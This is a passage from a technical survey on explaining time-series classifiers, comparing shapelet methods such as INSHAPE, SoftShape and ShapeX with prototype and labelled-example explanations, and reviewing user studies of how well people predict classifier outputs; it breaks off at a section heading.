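Theissler and colleagues call shapelets "improper" subsequences, which can also confuse readers. They define a proper subsequence of a series as a stretch taken directly from it, while an improper one need not have the same values as any stretch of it. Which term applies depends on the series the user wants explained. A shapelet cut from A1 is a proper subsequence of A1, but a new recording will usually contain only something similar, so calling the shapelet "improper" doesn't mean that the pattern is artificial.

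The review doesn't use this meaning consistently. In a summary, it describes proper subsequences as parts of the original series extracted during training, which would make every found shapelet proper. It also says that newer methods push shapelets "closer to proper subsequences", which seems to mean closer to real data. It would be clearer to ask separately whether the pattern occurs in some training series and whether it occurs in the series being classified. A found shapelet always occurs in some training series. INSHAPE's patterns always occur in the series being classified, because the program cuts them from that series.

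The division into subsequences and instances is more useful for judging explanations. In the drink-driving experiment that favoured past cases over rules, people saw whole cases with known outcomes. A fragment without a label lacks the full case and the outcome that made those cases easy to check, so counting shapelets as examples could mislead someone into assuming that the result applies to them too.

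### Borderline cases

Some programs keep the link between a shapelet and its source. For each shapelet, aeon stores a quality score, length, position, channel, the index of the source series and a class label. A display could use these to draw the whole source series with the shapelet in colour, showing the user the pattern and a labelled example together.

If the program cut the spike from B3, the link would lead to a series labelled B, and the user could see that this contradicts the rule for class A. But a user who assumed that the stored label was the class the spike indicates would read the rule backwards. If the program cut the spike from A1, the link would lead to a correctly labelled series, and the user would not see B3. It would be safer to list every training series within the threshold or, in a large dataset, only those whose labels disagree with the rule.

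A learned shapelet has no source series to link to, because the optimisation drew on many series at once. The program can find the most similar stretch in the training data, but that stretch is only a comparison. This makes a wrong label harder to trace. Suppose a learned spike matches A1, A2 and B3 equally well. Without regularisation, the logistic loss is lowest when the classifier gives all three a two-thirds probability of being class A. The user would see only that the classifier was less sure about every series with a spike.

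Learned shapelets should reveal less about individuals, since they don't have to copy anyone's record. But the methods for improving their readability work by making them resemble real segments of the training data, which weakens this protection.

Prototypes can also represent parts of series. Theissler and colleagues call these subsequence prototypes and warn against confusing them with prototypes of whole series. A subsequence prototype is as short as a shapelet, but it represents many similar subsequences, whether or not they separate the classes.

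Whether a curve is a whole series or part of one also depends on how the data was prepared. The review lists ProSeNet under subsequence prototypes, although its prototypes can also be complete training sequences. In ProSeNet's heart data, a complete sequence is one heartbeat, a short stretch of a patient's longer recording. The same curve can therefore be a labelled example in a dataset of heartbeats and a subsequence in a dataset of whole recordings.

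## Does the shapelet shown account for the prediction?

Ye and Keogh's decision tree for Gun/NoGun labels a series by comparing one distance with one threshold. A display of the shapelet, its best match in the series and the threshold is therefore a completely faithful explanation, meaning that it shows exactly what the classifier used.

A classifier that weighs many shapelets is harder to display, and researchers often show only the ones that matter most. Wang and colleagues explain one decision by drawing the two most prominent shapelets on the series. They then plot every series in the dataset according to how strongly it activates those two. The series being explained lies only among members of its own class, which they think can convince a user that the two shapelets are enough to classify it. The plot is good evidence that the two would have been enough, but the network has 60 filters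 per class, and the plot doesn't show what the others contributed.

Suppose an explanation shows only the strongest of 31 shapelets, which adds 2 to the score for class A, while each of the other 30 subtracts 0.1. The total is −1, so the label is B, even though the shapelet shown is evidence for A. If each of the other 30 added 0.1 instead, the shapelet shown would agree with the label but contribute only 40 per cent of the total.

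### Many small contributions

Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Shedding Light on Time Series Classification Using Interpretability Gated Networks*, describe a classifier of this kind, the Shapelet Bottleneck Model. It uses learned shapelets of six lengths, from 5 to 80 per cent of the series, normally with ten of each length in every channel. For each shapelet, the program finds the distance d to the best-matching window and converts it to

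p = exp(−(εd)²),

where ε is a constant, normally 1. Like ProSeNet's similarity to a prototype, p is 1 for an exact match and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. Each class has a weight w for every shapelet, and its score is the sum of w × p. To explain a decision, Wen and colleagues draw the shapelets with the largest w × p.

The weight is spread widely, with few large values. On 30 problems from the UEA archive, a public collection of multivariate series, an average of 41 per cent of the weights were larger than 0.1 in absolute value, but fewer than 3 per cent were larger than 1.

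Wen and colleagues tested faithfulness by removing one shapelet at a time, setting its p to zero, and correlating the resulting falls in the predicted class's probability with the shapelets' weights. The correlation was positive on all 30 datasets and above 0.5 on most. A weighted sum will tend to do well on this test, because setting p to zero removes exactly w × p from the class's score. The correlation is imperfect partly because a shapelet with a large weight contributes little to a series that barely contains it. The test confirms that the weights are a reasonable guide to each shapelet's individual effect, but it can't show that the few shapelets with the largest weights determined the prediction.

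Lee and colleagues tested that more directly in their May 2026 paper on INSHAPE. They made three earlier methods predict from only their top one, two or three shapelets, ranked by the size of the classifier's weights. The methods were the bottleneck model, the original learned shapelets, and ShapeNet, which converts stretches of different lengths into embeddings and picks representative ones by clustering. The table gives results for the 128 univariate problems in the UCR archive. Coverage is the share of a series that the shapelets span.

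| Method | Accuracy, top 1 | Accuracy, top 3 | Accuracy, all | Coverage, top 1 | Coverage, top 3 | Coverage, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned shapelets | 42% | 40% | 63% | 40% | 65% | 99% |
| ShapeNet | 32% | 34% | 72% | 28% | 58% | 89% |
| Bottleneck model | 40% | 42% | 74% | 45% | 68% | 98% |

Displaying every shapelet doesn't solve the problem either. Lee and colleagues also measured overlap, the share of a series that more than one shapelet covers, and found that it was between 77 and 97 per cent for the full sets. A complete display would therefore colour nearly the whole series, most of it more than once.

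On the UEA problems, the bottleneck model's accuracy fell from 73 per cent with all its shapelets to 25 per cent with one. The same model did well on the removal test on the same archive. The two results are compatible because each weight can accurately measure a small contribution while the prediction depends on the sum of dozens of contributions.

In the top-shapelet test, accuracy fell slightly when the classifier used three learned shapelets instead of one, which suggests that it kept the weights it had learned for the full set. If so, the test shows that the top shapelets can't reproduce this classifier's predictions, but a classifier trained from the start on one or three shapelets might do much better. Lee and colleagues also ranked shapelets by weight alone, so their top shapelets may not be the ones with the largest w × p for a particular series.

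### Showing everything the predictor receives

Lee and colleagues designed INSHAPE so that nothing outside the displayed patterns reaches the part that predicts the class. It works in four steps:

1. **Cutting.** A program called PELT splits the series where its behaviour changes. It adds up a cost for the variation inside each segment and a penalty, β, for each cut, and finds the cuts with the lowest total.
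2. **Selecting.** A neural network, the selector, gives each segment a probability of being kept. During training, the program decides at random whether to keep the segment, using that probability.
3. **Masking.** The program sets every point in the dropped segments to zero.
4. **Predicting.** A second network, the predictor, classifies the masked series. It has the design of InceptionTime, a convolutional network with filters of several lengths.

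The query from the four-series example, (0,0,0,3,0,0,0,0), shows how the penalty β works. PELT minimises the sum of the segments' scores plus β for each cut. Here a segment's score is the sum of squared deviations from its mean, which is simpler than the measure Lee and colleagues suggest. With no cuts, the total is 7.875. With a cut on each side of the spike, every segment is constant, so the total is 2β. A single cut never gives the lowest total. PELT therefore isolates the spike if β is below about 3.94 and leaves the series whole if β is higher.

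The two networks learn together to reduce the classification error plus a penalty on how much the selector keeps. A random choice between keeping and dropping a segment has no derivative, so Lee and colleagues use an approximate one to pass the predictor's errors back to the selector. The selector processes each segment separately, but it can still learn from these errors which kinds of segment are useful together.

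INSHAPE's accuracy on the 128 UCR problems was 84 per cent, the highest of the seven shapelet methods compared. The next best scored 78. INSHAPE kept an average of 2.4 segments per series. On the 30 multivariate problems, it led the bottleneck model by only 74.3 per cent to 72.8. On 18 of the UCR problems, replacing PELT's cuts with fixed-length segments lowered accuracy from 87 per cent to between 77 and 80, and raised the average number of segments from 2.7 to between 4.4 and 5.5.

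INSHAPE cuts its patterns from each series separately, so it doesn't directly provide a pattern for a whole class. To get one, Lee and colleagues run the trained selector over all the training series and cluster the kept segments of each class, measuring distance with an approximate form of time warping. The centre of each cluster becomes a class-level pattern. They choose between 5 and 15 clusters per class and remove near duplicates.

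In a dataset of heartbeats, two classes share an early pattern but usually differ in the later one. The class-level patterns also occur in both classes, at different rates, so a user can't identify a class from any one of them. Lee and colleagues replaced every kept segment with the nearest class-level pattern, stretched or compressed to fit. Accuracy on the 18 problems was 81 per cent, about five points lower than with the original segments.

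### Is half of a series a short explanation?

On average, the 2.4 segments covered 49 per cent of the series. In a 150-point Gun/NoGun recording, that would be about 74 points, nearly twice the length of the shapelet in the STUMPY tutorial. An ordinary display of the top two shapelets would cover a similar share of a series, 46 per cent for ShapeNet and 56 per cent for learned shapelets.

In INSHAPE, the predictor never receives the values in the unmarked half of the series. A doctor who sees an artefact there therefore knows that it didn't enter the final calculation, although it might have affected the cuts. In an ordinary display, the unmarked half may have changed the label through shapelets that aren't on the screen.

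The number of segments is a poor measure of how short an explanation is. Lee and colleagues varied the cutting penalty on the 18 problems, scaling it by the length of the series.

| Scaled penalty | Accuracy | Segments kept | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 84% | 2.3 | 53% |
| 0.1 (default) | 87% | 2.7 | 48% |
| 1 | 82% | 1.8 | 56% |
| 5 | 84% | 1.1 | 70% |
| 10 | 79% | 0.9 | 82% |

With a penalty of 5, the user sees about one segment instead of nearly three, but that segment covers 70 per cent of the series, which is close to showing the whole case without its label.

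Coverage and overlap measure how tidy a display is, not whether it marks the right place. A method that always coloured the first three points would have very low coverage and no overlap. INSHAPE's overlap is zero because it cuts the series into separate pieces.

### How a mask can give away the label

The predictor's input shows where the gaps are, though not the values hidden there. If we add 1 to every value in the four-series example so that gaps show up as zeros, the query becomes (1,1,1,4,1,1,1,1) and B1 becomes eight ones. If the selector learns to keep flat segments and drop spikes, the predictor receives (1,1,1,0,1,1,1,1) for the query and eight ones for B1. It can then label the first A and the second B just by checking for a gap.

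The accuracy would be perfect, but the explanation would be backwards because the screen would colour the query's seven flat points and leave the spike grey. In this problem, called label leakage, the selector uses information in the parts it hides and passes it to the predictor through the position of the gaps.

Two features of INSHAPE make leakage harder. Its penalty on the amount kept is larger for seven flat points than for one spike. The selector also examines one segment at a time, so it can't infer the class from the whole series and then choose any gap. But one segment is sometimes enough to reveal the class, as the spike is here, and the penalty is low for any short signal, whether or not its values matter.

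A predictor can also use the absence of any kept segments as a signal. At the highest cutting penalty, INSHAPE kept an average of 0.94 segments per series, so it must have kept none from some series, yet it still labelled them. The predictor receives the same blank input for all of these series, so the label can depend only on the input being blank. The user would see nothing marked, as when no shapelet matches.

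The test with class-level patterns doesn't rule out leakage, because the replacements go into the same places and so the gaps don't move. A predictor that used only the gaps would have kept its accuracy. Accuracy fell by five points, which suggests that the shapes had some effect but doesn't show how much of the remaining accuracy came from the gaps. The artificial series with two peaks, described in the previous section, are more reassuring, because Lee and colleagues' plots show that INSHAPE kept the peaks. But the peaks were the only structure in those otherwise noisy series, and information could leak in many more ways in real recordings.

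One way to look for leakage is to set every kept point to 1 and train a new predictor on the result. If the new predictor is still accurate, the positions of the gaps contain much of the information about the label. This doesn't prove leakage, because position can be a legitimate clue.

A stronger test is to train a second predictor on series with stretches hidden at random, regardless of class or segment boundaries. The gaps then carry no information about the label, so this predictor has to learn from the visible values. Given (1,1,1,0,1,1,1,1), it couldn't determine whether the gap hid a spike. If it did much worse than the original predictor on series masked by the selector, the original was probably relying on the gaps.

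### Two ways to add a neural network

Wen and colleagues accept that shapelets can't capture everything. Their larger model, InterpGN, adds an ordinary neural network that sees the whole series, and uses the bottleneck model's own confidence to decide how much the network counts. If the bottleneck model gives C classes the probabilities r₁ to r_C, its confidence is

η = [C(r₁² + … + r_C²) − 1] / (C − 1).

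The final scores are η times the bottleneck model's scores plus (1 − η) times the network's. The weight η is 0 when all classes are equally likely and 1 when the model is certain. For two classes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.64.

On the 30 UEA problems, the bottleneck model alone had an average accuracy of 72.6 per cent, the network alone 74.6 and the combination 76.0. The average η was 0.44, so more than half of the weight went to the network, whose workings the display doesn't show. The results varied greatly between problems. On BasicMotions, the bottleneck model alone had perfect accuracy. On EigenWorms, its accuracy was 58.2 per cent and the combination's was 83.5, so a display of shapelets would leave a large part of the combination's accuracy unexplained.

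InterpGN can also ignore the network whenever η is above a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.5, its average accuracy was only about a third of a percentage point lower than when it always used the network. This helps with explanation because the program can show the user, in each case, whether the shapelets alone produced the label. The user would still have to work through the long list of small weights.

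Readers can infer too much from shapelets even when the display is faithful to the model. Wen and colleagues used the models to predict deaths in intensive care, on a sample of 3,000 cases in which half the patients survived. InterpGN was right in 70.3 per cent of cases and the bottleneck model in 65.8 per cent. Wen and colleagues interpret the shapelets shown for one patient as meaning that the patient died because of a falling heart rate, rising blood pressure and a drop in oxygen, but the shapelets can at most explain why the model predicted death.

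*Learning Soft Sparse Shapes for Efficient Time-Series Classification* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) combines the two parts much more closely. Its model, SoftShape, converts overlapping windows of the series into embeddings and gives each a score between 0 and 1. It scales the higher-scoring half by their scores and merges the rest into a single embedding. A router then assigns each window to a small expert network, which processes it separately, while a shared network processes all the windows in order. After several such layers, SoftShape makes a class prediction from each embedding and averages the predictions, weighted by the scores. The display colours windows red if they support the predicted class and blue if they count against it.

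By the last layer, a window's embedding also contains information from other windows and from the merged half. A red window therefore marks the location of the final evidence, which may have come from elsewhere. On the Trace dataset, the highest scores fall where the two classes visibly differ. This makes the display plausible, but it doesn't test how much the other windows contributed.

Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that the other windows matter. When they discarded the lower-scoring half of the windows instead of merging it, SoftShape's accuracy on the 128 UCR problems fell from 93.3 to 91.2 per cent. Without the shared network, accuracy fell to 90.2, so the relations between windows also affect the label, and colouring single windows doesn't show those relations. Merging seems to preserve most of what discarding would lose. On 18 problems, accuracy was 94.5 per cent with no merging,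 94.4 with half of the windows merged, and 92.5 with 90 per cent merged.

Lee and colleagues also tried a version of SoftShape that uses only the top-scoring windows, with about the same coverage as INSHAPE. Its accuracy was 78.2 per cent, compared with 84.0 for the full version and 84.1 for INSHAPE. This is the best support for INSHAPE's design, since INSHAPE matched the full version of SoftShape, which uses the whole series.

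The two papers' accuracy figures can't be combined. Full SoftShape scored 93.3 per cent in one and 84.0 per cent in the other, although both describe the same collection of problems and the same 60/20/20 split into training, validation and test data. INSHAPE's accuracy therefore can't be judged against the 91.8 per cent that Liu and colleagues report for InceptionTime on unmasked series. Measuring how much the mask reduces accuracy would require training INSHAPE's predictor on whole series under the same conditions.

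### ShapeX: explaining an existing classifier

*ShapeX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) explains an existing black-box classifier without replacing it, using shapelets to choose which parts of the series to test. The method first learns a small set of shapelets, trained to predict the class, resemble real stretches of the data, and differ from each other. For a new series, the points where a shapelet matches strongly form that shapelet's segment.

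ShapeX then runs the black box on altered copies of the series. In each copy, it keeps some segments and replaces the other parts with straight lines between their end points. Straight lines avoid the sudden jumps that a block of zeros can create. Replacing the spike in the four-series query this way would leave a flat line.

Each segment's score is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. It is the average change in the black box's output when the segment is restored, over all the orders in which the segments could be restored. With N segments, the value for segment n is

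φₙ = the sum, over every set G of other segments, of [|G|! (N − |G| − 1)! / N!] × [f(G with n) − f(G)],

where |G| is the number of segments in G and f(G) is the output when only those segments are kept. Suppose that there are two segments, and that the black box's probability for class A is 0.2 with neither, 0.7 with the first, 0.3 with the second and 0.9 with both. The first segment adds 0.5 if it is restored first and 0.6 if it is restored second, so its value is 0.55. The second adds 0.1 or 0.2, so its value is 0.15. Together they account for the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

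The number of sets of segments doubles with each added segment. ShapeX therefore scores each segment using only sets of segments connected to it in time, so its values are approximations.

Huang and colleagues first tested ShapeX on data where the important points are known. They made artificial series of 800 points and inserted short patterns whose number or type determined the class. They also used heart recordings annotated by experts. They scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if the method ranks every important point above every other point. The black box was a transformer, a common type of neural network. For the last column, they used the strength of the shapelet matches as the explanation, without scoring segments.

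| Data | ShapeX | Best other method | Shapelet matches alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patterns, same height as background | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Number of patterns, taller than background | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Type of pattern, same height as background | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Heart recordings | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

ShapeX is clearly better than the other methods at finding the important points, although it sometimes marks too many. On a fourth artificial dataset, with taller patterns of different types, its recall was 0.90 but its precision was 0.43, compared with 0.89 for the most precise method.

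ShapeX learns its shapelets from the true labels, not from the black box's predictions, so the shapelet matches don't depend on the black box. Yet the last column shows that these matches alone beat the best other method in all four rows. A method can therefore score well on this test by finding where the classes differ, without finding what the black box used. When the black box is accurate and the inserted pattern is the only difference between the classes, the black box probably used that pattern. But in heart recordings, a classifier might rely on something the experts didn't mark.

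Huang and colleagues also replaced the transformer with two other kinds of network. ShapeX's score on the heart recordings stayed at 0.72 with both, while the score of an older method, TimeX, ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. They take this stability as a sign that the explanations are robust. It could equally mean that the explanation depends more on the data than on the classifier. If two classifiers work differently, their explanations should differ.

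The second kind of test, occlusion, does involve the black box. Huang and colleagues used each explanation method to rank the points of a series, altered a growing share of the lowest-ranked points, and measured how well the black box still separated the classes. If it still separates them well, the unaltered points are enough for it to work. Across 112 UCR datasets, ShapeX had the best average performance at every share of altered points, though no method was best on every dataset.

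This is better evidence of faithfulness than agreement with expert marks, but it has two weaknesses. Altered series may look unlike anything in the training data, and a black box can fail on them for that reason alone. ShapeX keeps unbroken stretches, which may disturb a series less than keeping scattered points, so part of its lead could come from more natural-looking input. The test also measures performance against the true labels. When the black box is wrong, a faithful explanation should identify the points that caused the error, and keeping those points would lower the score.

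Huang and colleagues go further and describe the explanations as causal. This is right in a narrow sense, because changing a segment and rerunning the black box is an experiment on the black box. They prove that the Shapley value equals the average effect of keeping a segment on the model's output, but their proof doesn't establish what causes the class in the world. For example, in X-ray outlines of finger bones, ShapeX highlights the growth plate region, which doctors use to judge whether a bone is mature. This explanation makes medical sense, but doctors would use the same criterion whatever the black box did.

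A sharper test would compare two black boxes that rely on different patterns. Suppose every series in class A has both a spike and a dip. One classifier is trained on copies with the dips smoothed away, and the other on copies with the spikes smoothed away. Both could label the original series correctly. A faithful explanation would mark the spike for the first classifier and the dip for the second. ShapeX's Shapley values might differ between the two classifiers, but the shapelet matches would be the same.

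## What user studies show about patterns and examples

An explanation can show exactly what a classifier used and still not help the person looking at it. Shapelets and labelled examples therefore also have to be judged by what people can do with them, such as predicting how the classifier will label a new series or noticing when it is wrong.

In forward simulation, participants study an explanation and then predict which class the classifier will choose for new series. An answer is right if it matches the classifier's choice, even when the classifier is wrong. To measure judgement, researchers instead show participants the classifier's suggestion and ask for the true class. Participants should follow the suggestion only when it is correct. Many studies also ask how confident participants feel or which explanation they prefer, but these answers don't measure how well they did.

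### The missing trial

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have given people shapelets and labelled examples for the same series and compared how well they did with each. In 2022 Theissler and colleagues found that only a small minority of researchers had run a user study on the methods in their review, and none had done so for the methods based on subsequences, the group that includes shapelets. The two anthropologists who recognised Ye and Keogh's arrowhead patterns gave an expert opinion but did not take a test.

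Newer work on shapelets still relies mostly on plots and known answers. Huang and colleagues, for example, plotted their shapelets beside those of an earlier method, ShapeFormer, and argued that only theirs lined up with the points known to matter.

A fair trial would be hard to design because researchers would need to explain the same classifier in both ways. They could show one group the pattern from a shapelet tree and the other group labelled training series that end up in the same branch. If the second group saw a nearest neighbour instead, the two groups would be predicting different classifiers, and one might be easier to predict. The groups could also have different right answers. In the four-series example, the shapelet rule labels the query A, while the Euclidean nearest neighbour labels it B.

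Several studies have tested people on other kinds of time-series explanation. *Interpretable Models for Understanding Immersive Simulations* (2019) used forward simulation for models that divide a recording into periods. The recordings came from students interacting with a simulated ecosystem. *TSFeatLIME* tested whether 160 participants could predict the output of a forecasting model. In *Evaluating explainability of time series models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues measured forward simulation and satisfaction separately among 14 control-room operators at two industrial sites.

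### Adding a written pattern to the examples

The closest substitute for a direct trial is a 2026 study by Martí-Pérez, Bontveit and colleagues, *LLMs as Verbal Translation Layer for TSC Explanations*, which tests whether people do better when a description of the pattern accompanies the examples. To explain MiniRocket, a fast classifier built on convolutional filters, they picked three typical training series, or prototypes, for each class. They gave these as line plots to a language model, OpenAI's GPT 5.1, which wrote a few short rules per class. All the labels came from MiniRocket, because the aim was to teach people how the classifier behaves.

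The twenty participants were computer science graduate students or people with similar technical training. Each did one task with Chinatown, a set of pedestrian counts with 24 points per series, and one with ECG200, a set of heartbeats with 96 points. The researchers didn't tell them where the data came from. Participants saw only the prototypes in one task, and both the prototypes and the rules in the other. Four groups of five covered the different combinations and orders. In each task, participants classified ten new series and rated their confidence in every answer from 1 to 5.

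| Dataset | Agreement with classifier, prototypes only | Agreement, prototypes and rules | Confidence, prototypes only | Confidence, prototypes and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinatown | 79.8% | 93.0% | about 3.1 | about 3.8 |
| ECG200 | 77.0% | 79.3% | 2.68 | 4.13 |
| Both | 78.4% | 86.1% | 2.90 | 3.94 |

The confidence figures for Chinatown follow from the other two rows, since ten people did each version of each task.

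Thirteen participants did better with the rules, four did equally well and three did worse. If the rules made no difference, a result this strong would come up less than 2 per cent of the time (p = 0.017). The researchers call it only a promising trend because the sample is small. Each participant's two scores also come from different datasets, so an individual's improvement may only mean that one dataset was easier. The balanced groups even this out on average.

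Nearly all of the gain came from the Chinatown dataset, where the classes differ in one place, the left end of the curve. According to the rules, series in one class start at a moderate level and then drop by at least 0.15, while series in the other stay close to zero early on and vary little. A participant can therefore ignore the rest of the curve.

The ECG200 rules are based on how quickly the curve recovers from an early valley and whether it later has an upward bump or drifts downwards. They also contain words such as "often", "sharp" and "tends to", so readers have to judge borderline cases themselves. In interviews, participants named this vagueness as the main source of confusion.

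### Confidence without accuracy

On ECG200, the rules raised participants' accuracy by about two percentage points and their confidence by almost one and a half points on a five-point scale. Participants given the rules were also more confident on ECG200 than on Chinatown, although they were right much less often and the rules had improved accuracy less. A different group of ten people used the rules on each dataset, so differences between the groups may explain part of this.

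Martí-Pérez and colleagues think the rules made participants feel more guided, and they warn that such explanations could make people overconfident about ambiguous cases in high-stakes settings. A questionnaire would not have revealed the problem, because participants rated the version with rules as easier to apply and gave its explanations a higher average quality rating across both datasets (3.70, compared with 2.75 without rules).

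The rules describe patterns, but they are not shapelets. MiniRocket never used them, since GPT 5.1 wrote them afterwards by comparing pictures. The Chinatown rules also depend on position and height, which many shapelet methods ignore. So the study suggests that people can use a local pattern once someone points it out, but it doesn't show that they would notice the pattern equally well from a shapelet found by a program.

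The study also doesn't show that a pattern can replace the examples, because no participant saw the rules without examples. In the interviews, participants generally preferred both.

The test favoured the rules in one respect. GPT 5.1 wrote three sets for each dataset, and participants got the set that had worked best when GPT 5.1 itself applied it to new series. Its rules for the heartbeats in ECG200 changed considerably from one run to the next. Newer models have since overtaken GPT 5.1 and might write clearer rules for the heartbeats, but the underlying difficulty would remain if the classes really do differ in several places at once.

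### When prototypes alone were enough

Before testing people, Martí-Pérez and colleagues had GPT 5.1 do the forward simulation on four datasets. They compared its scores with those of people in an earlier study who had seen only prototypes and had also classified ten new series each.

| Agreement with classifier | Chinatown | UMD | ECG200 | SonyAIBORobotSurface1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, prototypes only | 66% | 96% | 72% | 72% |
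| GPT 5.1, prototypes only | 70% | 38% | 70% | 58% |
| GPT 5.1, rules written from prototypes | 97% | 92% | 67% | 57% |

UMD has three classes of equal size, so guessing would be right about 33 per cent of the time. GPT 5.1 did little better than that when given the prototypes, while people were almost always right. The human result is the best for labelled examples in any of these studies. Participants didn't need the relevant part of the curve marked for them, and written rules could have raised their accuracy by at most four percentage points.

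The UMD results also show why a language model is a poor substitute for human participants. GPT 5.1's results alone would suggest that the prototypes are nearly useless and the rules essential. The researchers acknowledge that their automatic test can't replace a human one, and that it may favour the rules because the same model wrote and applied them.

The human scores depend a good deal on who takes part. With prototypes alone, agreement on the Chinatown dataset was 66 per cent in the earlier study and 79.8 per cent in the later one. Among the 20 participants in the later study, those more experienced at reading time-series plots did better (a correlation of 0.51), but familiarity with machine learning made almost no difference (0.09). Doctors who read heart recordings every day might therefore get more from a labelled example than these students did.

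### Simplifying an example

If a whole series is too much to take in, a program can redraw it with fewer bends. Marti-Perez, Håvardstun and colleagues (2025) tested four ways to do this in *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification*, each of which keeps some of the points and joins them with straight lines. Unlike a shapelet, the simplified example still covers the whole series, but it loses detail.

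The researchers measure simplifications by their complexity and loyalty. Complexity is the share of points kept. A series of n points redrawn with s line segments keeps s + 1 points, so its complexity is (s + 1)/n. Loyalty is the share of series that the classifier puts in the same class before and after simplification.

Loyalty can be misleading when one class is much larger than the other. Suppose a classifier puts 90 of 100 series in class A, and a crude simplification makes all 100 look like class A. Loyalty is 90 per cent, although the simplification has destroyed every sign of class B. The researchers therefore also calculate

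kappa loyalty = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance. In this example both are 0.9, so kappa loyalty is zero.

On 28 datasets with a convolutional network as the classifier, the most accurate of the four methods needed an average of 17 per cent of the points to reach 90 per cent loyalty, and 22 per cent to reach 95 per cent. This method looks for the set of line segments that minimises the squared distance from the original series plus a fixed penalty per segment.

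A loyal simplification can still omit what matters, as the four-series example shows. Joining the first and last points of the query, (0,0,0,3,0,0,0,0), gives a flat line at zero. The Euclidean nearest-neighbour classifier labels both the query and the flat line B, so the simplification is loyal, but the user no longer sees the spike. The shapelet rule labels the query A and the flat line B, so the same simplification is disloyal for that classifier. Keeping the first, third, fourth, fifth and last points would reproduce the query exactly.

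The researchers also taught an older language model, GPT-4.1, with four simplified prototypes per class and asked it to classify simplified test series. Its accuracy on ECG200 peaked at 86 per cent with 53 line segments, even though 12 were enough to keep the classifier's label in 95 per cent of cases. A version just detailed enough for the classifier may therefore be too crude for a learner. A later version of the work added a test with people, and the human scores in the table above come from participants who saw the unsimplified prototypes.

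Håvardstun and colleagues gave users more freedom to explore by building an interactive tool that shows prototypes and counterfactuals and lets users inspect the model. They tested it by forward simulation in 2024. According to the 2025 paper on simplification, users without expertise could not make use of this freedom. Håvardstun and colleagues had warned against expecting very high accuracy, because people find time series hard to read.

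### Replacing the curve with a drawing

In *PIP*, Ghods and Cook (2022) used pictures instead of curves. Someone first sketches a picture for each class, such as walking upstairs. A neural network then learns prototypes and how to turn each one into a picture. A prototype on the border between two classes can look like a blend of two sketches.

Thirty-five people, ten of them clinicians, tried to predict a model's output for body movements, car diagnostics and spoken Arabic digits. They used the drawings, an ordinary decision tree and prototypes plotted as waveforms. They rated trust from 1 (most) to 5 (least).

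| Measure | Drawings | Decision tree | Waveform prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 90% | 79% | 35% |
| Average time | 12 seconds | 58 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Average trust rating | 2.38 | 2.20 | 2.96 |
| People who found it the most interpretable | 24 | 11 | 0 |

Participants did very badly with the waveforms, and for the spoken digits, which have ten classes, no participant found the right answer. This may be weaker evidence against showing people whole series than it seems, because a drawing also works as a class label. The display gives a similarity score above each prototype, so a participant who sees drawings only has to find the highest score and name what the picture shows. With the waveforms, participants apparently had to recognise the class from the curve. They would probably have done much better than 35 per cent with labelled examples, which have the class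 name beside them.

A drawing also gives less information about the series than a waveform does. It shows that the model found the recording similar to walking upstairs, but not which part was similar. Users can therefore have high agreement with the model without understanding how it reached its answer.

Trust did not match performance in this study either. On average, participants trusted the decision tree slightly more than the drawings, although they predicted its output less accurately and took almost five times as long. Ten of the 11 people who chose the tree as the most interpretable had a background in science or engineering. Ghods and Cook report that these participants liked being able to follow the model's decision and correct the model or the data. Clinicians said they would not spend time on the tree or the raw curves when a decision was urgent.

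### Highlighted features against similar cases

The best direct comparison of the two kinds of explanation comes from outside time series. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to make decisions with help from a classifier. Half judged from census details whether someone earned more than $50,000, and half guessed a person's profession from a short biography.

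Participants first answered 16 questions alone. They then answered the same questions while seeing the classifier's prediction and an explanation, with eight questions for each kind of explanation. One kind showed which features counted for or against the prediction, using bars for the census details and coloured words for the biographies. The other showed the two most similar training cases, each with its true label and the classifier's prediction for it. The researchers deliberately included many of the classifier's mistakes, so it was right on only 62.5 per cent of the questions.

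| Correct answers | People alone | With highlighted features | With similar cases | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% | 62.5% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% | 62.5% |

People shown similar cases did better than people alone or the classifier alone. The improvement over people alone was statistically significant for professions and borderline for income. Copying the label of the nearest case would have been only 60 to 63 per cent accurate on a larger set of test cases, so participants must also have reasoned about the cases.

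The difference arose mainly when the classifier was wrong. Highlighted features then made people less accurate than they had been working alone, because they followed the wrong prediction more often. Showing people similar cases did not have this effect. One participant complained that the coloured words made them "think less", and another described scanning the colours instead of reading the biography.

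Highlighting had an advantage in one situation, when a participant's first answer was wrong and the classifier was right. For professions, people with highlighted features accepted the correction 72 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent, and for income 71 against 67 per cent. However, people who defer more readily to a classifier also accept more of its mistakes.

Participants' preferences barely reflected these results. Eleven participants preferred the highlighted features, ten preferred the similar cases and five had no preference. Seven of the 11 who preferred the features had done better with the cases. Those who liked the features often said the features were quicker to take in.

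These results don't necessarily apply to shapelets. The highlights came from LIME, which approximates a trained classifier, whereas a small shapelet tree can show exactly what it used. There were also few participants, most of them experienced with machine learning, and having to think aloud may have made them more careful than usual.

The cases in this study also showed whether the classifier had been right about them, which an ordinary labelled example doesn't. When it had been wrong about both similar cases, participants took this as a warning and often overruled the classifier. The neighbour shown by a one-nearest-neighbour classifier can't provide this warning, because the classifier's prediction is always that neighbour's label. To provide it, a display would have to show the true labels of past cases beside the labels the classifier gives them when their own records are excluded.

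Earlier studies disagree about how useful examples are, and Chen and colleagues suggest that this may depend on which cases participants see. Wang and Yin found that examples helped less than highlighted features, but they showed only cases that the classifier had got right. In a study of image classification by Kim and colleagues, people shown prototypes followed wrong predictions less often than people shown highlighted features.

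### What clinicians wanted to see

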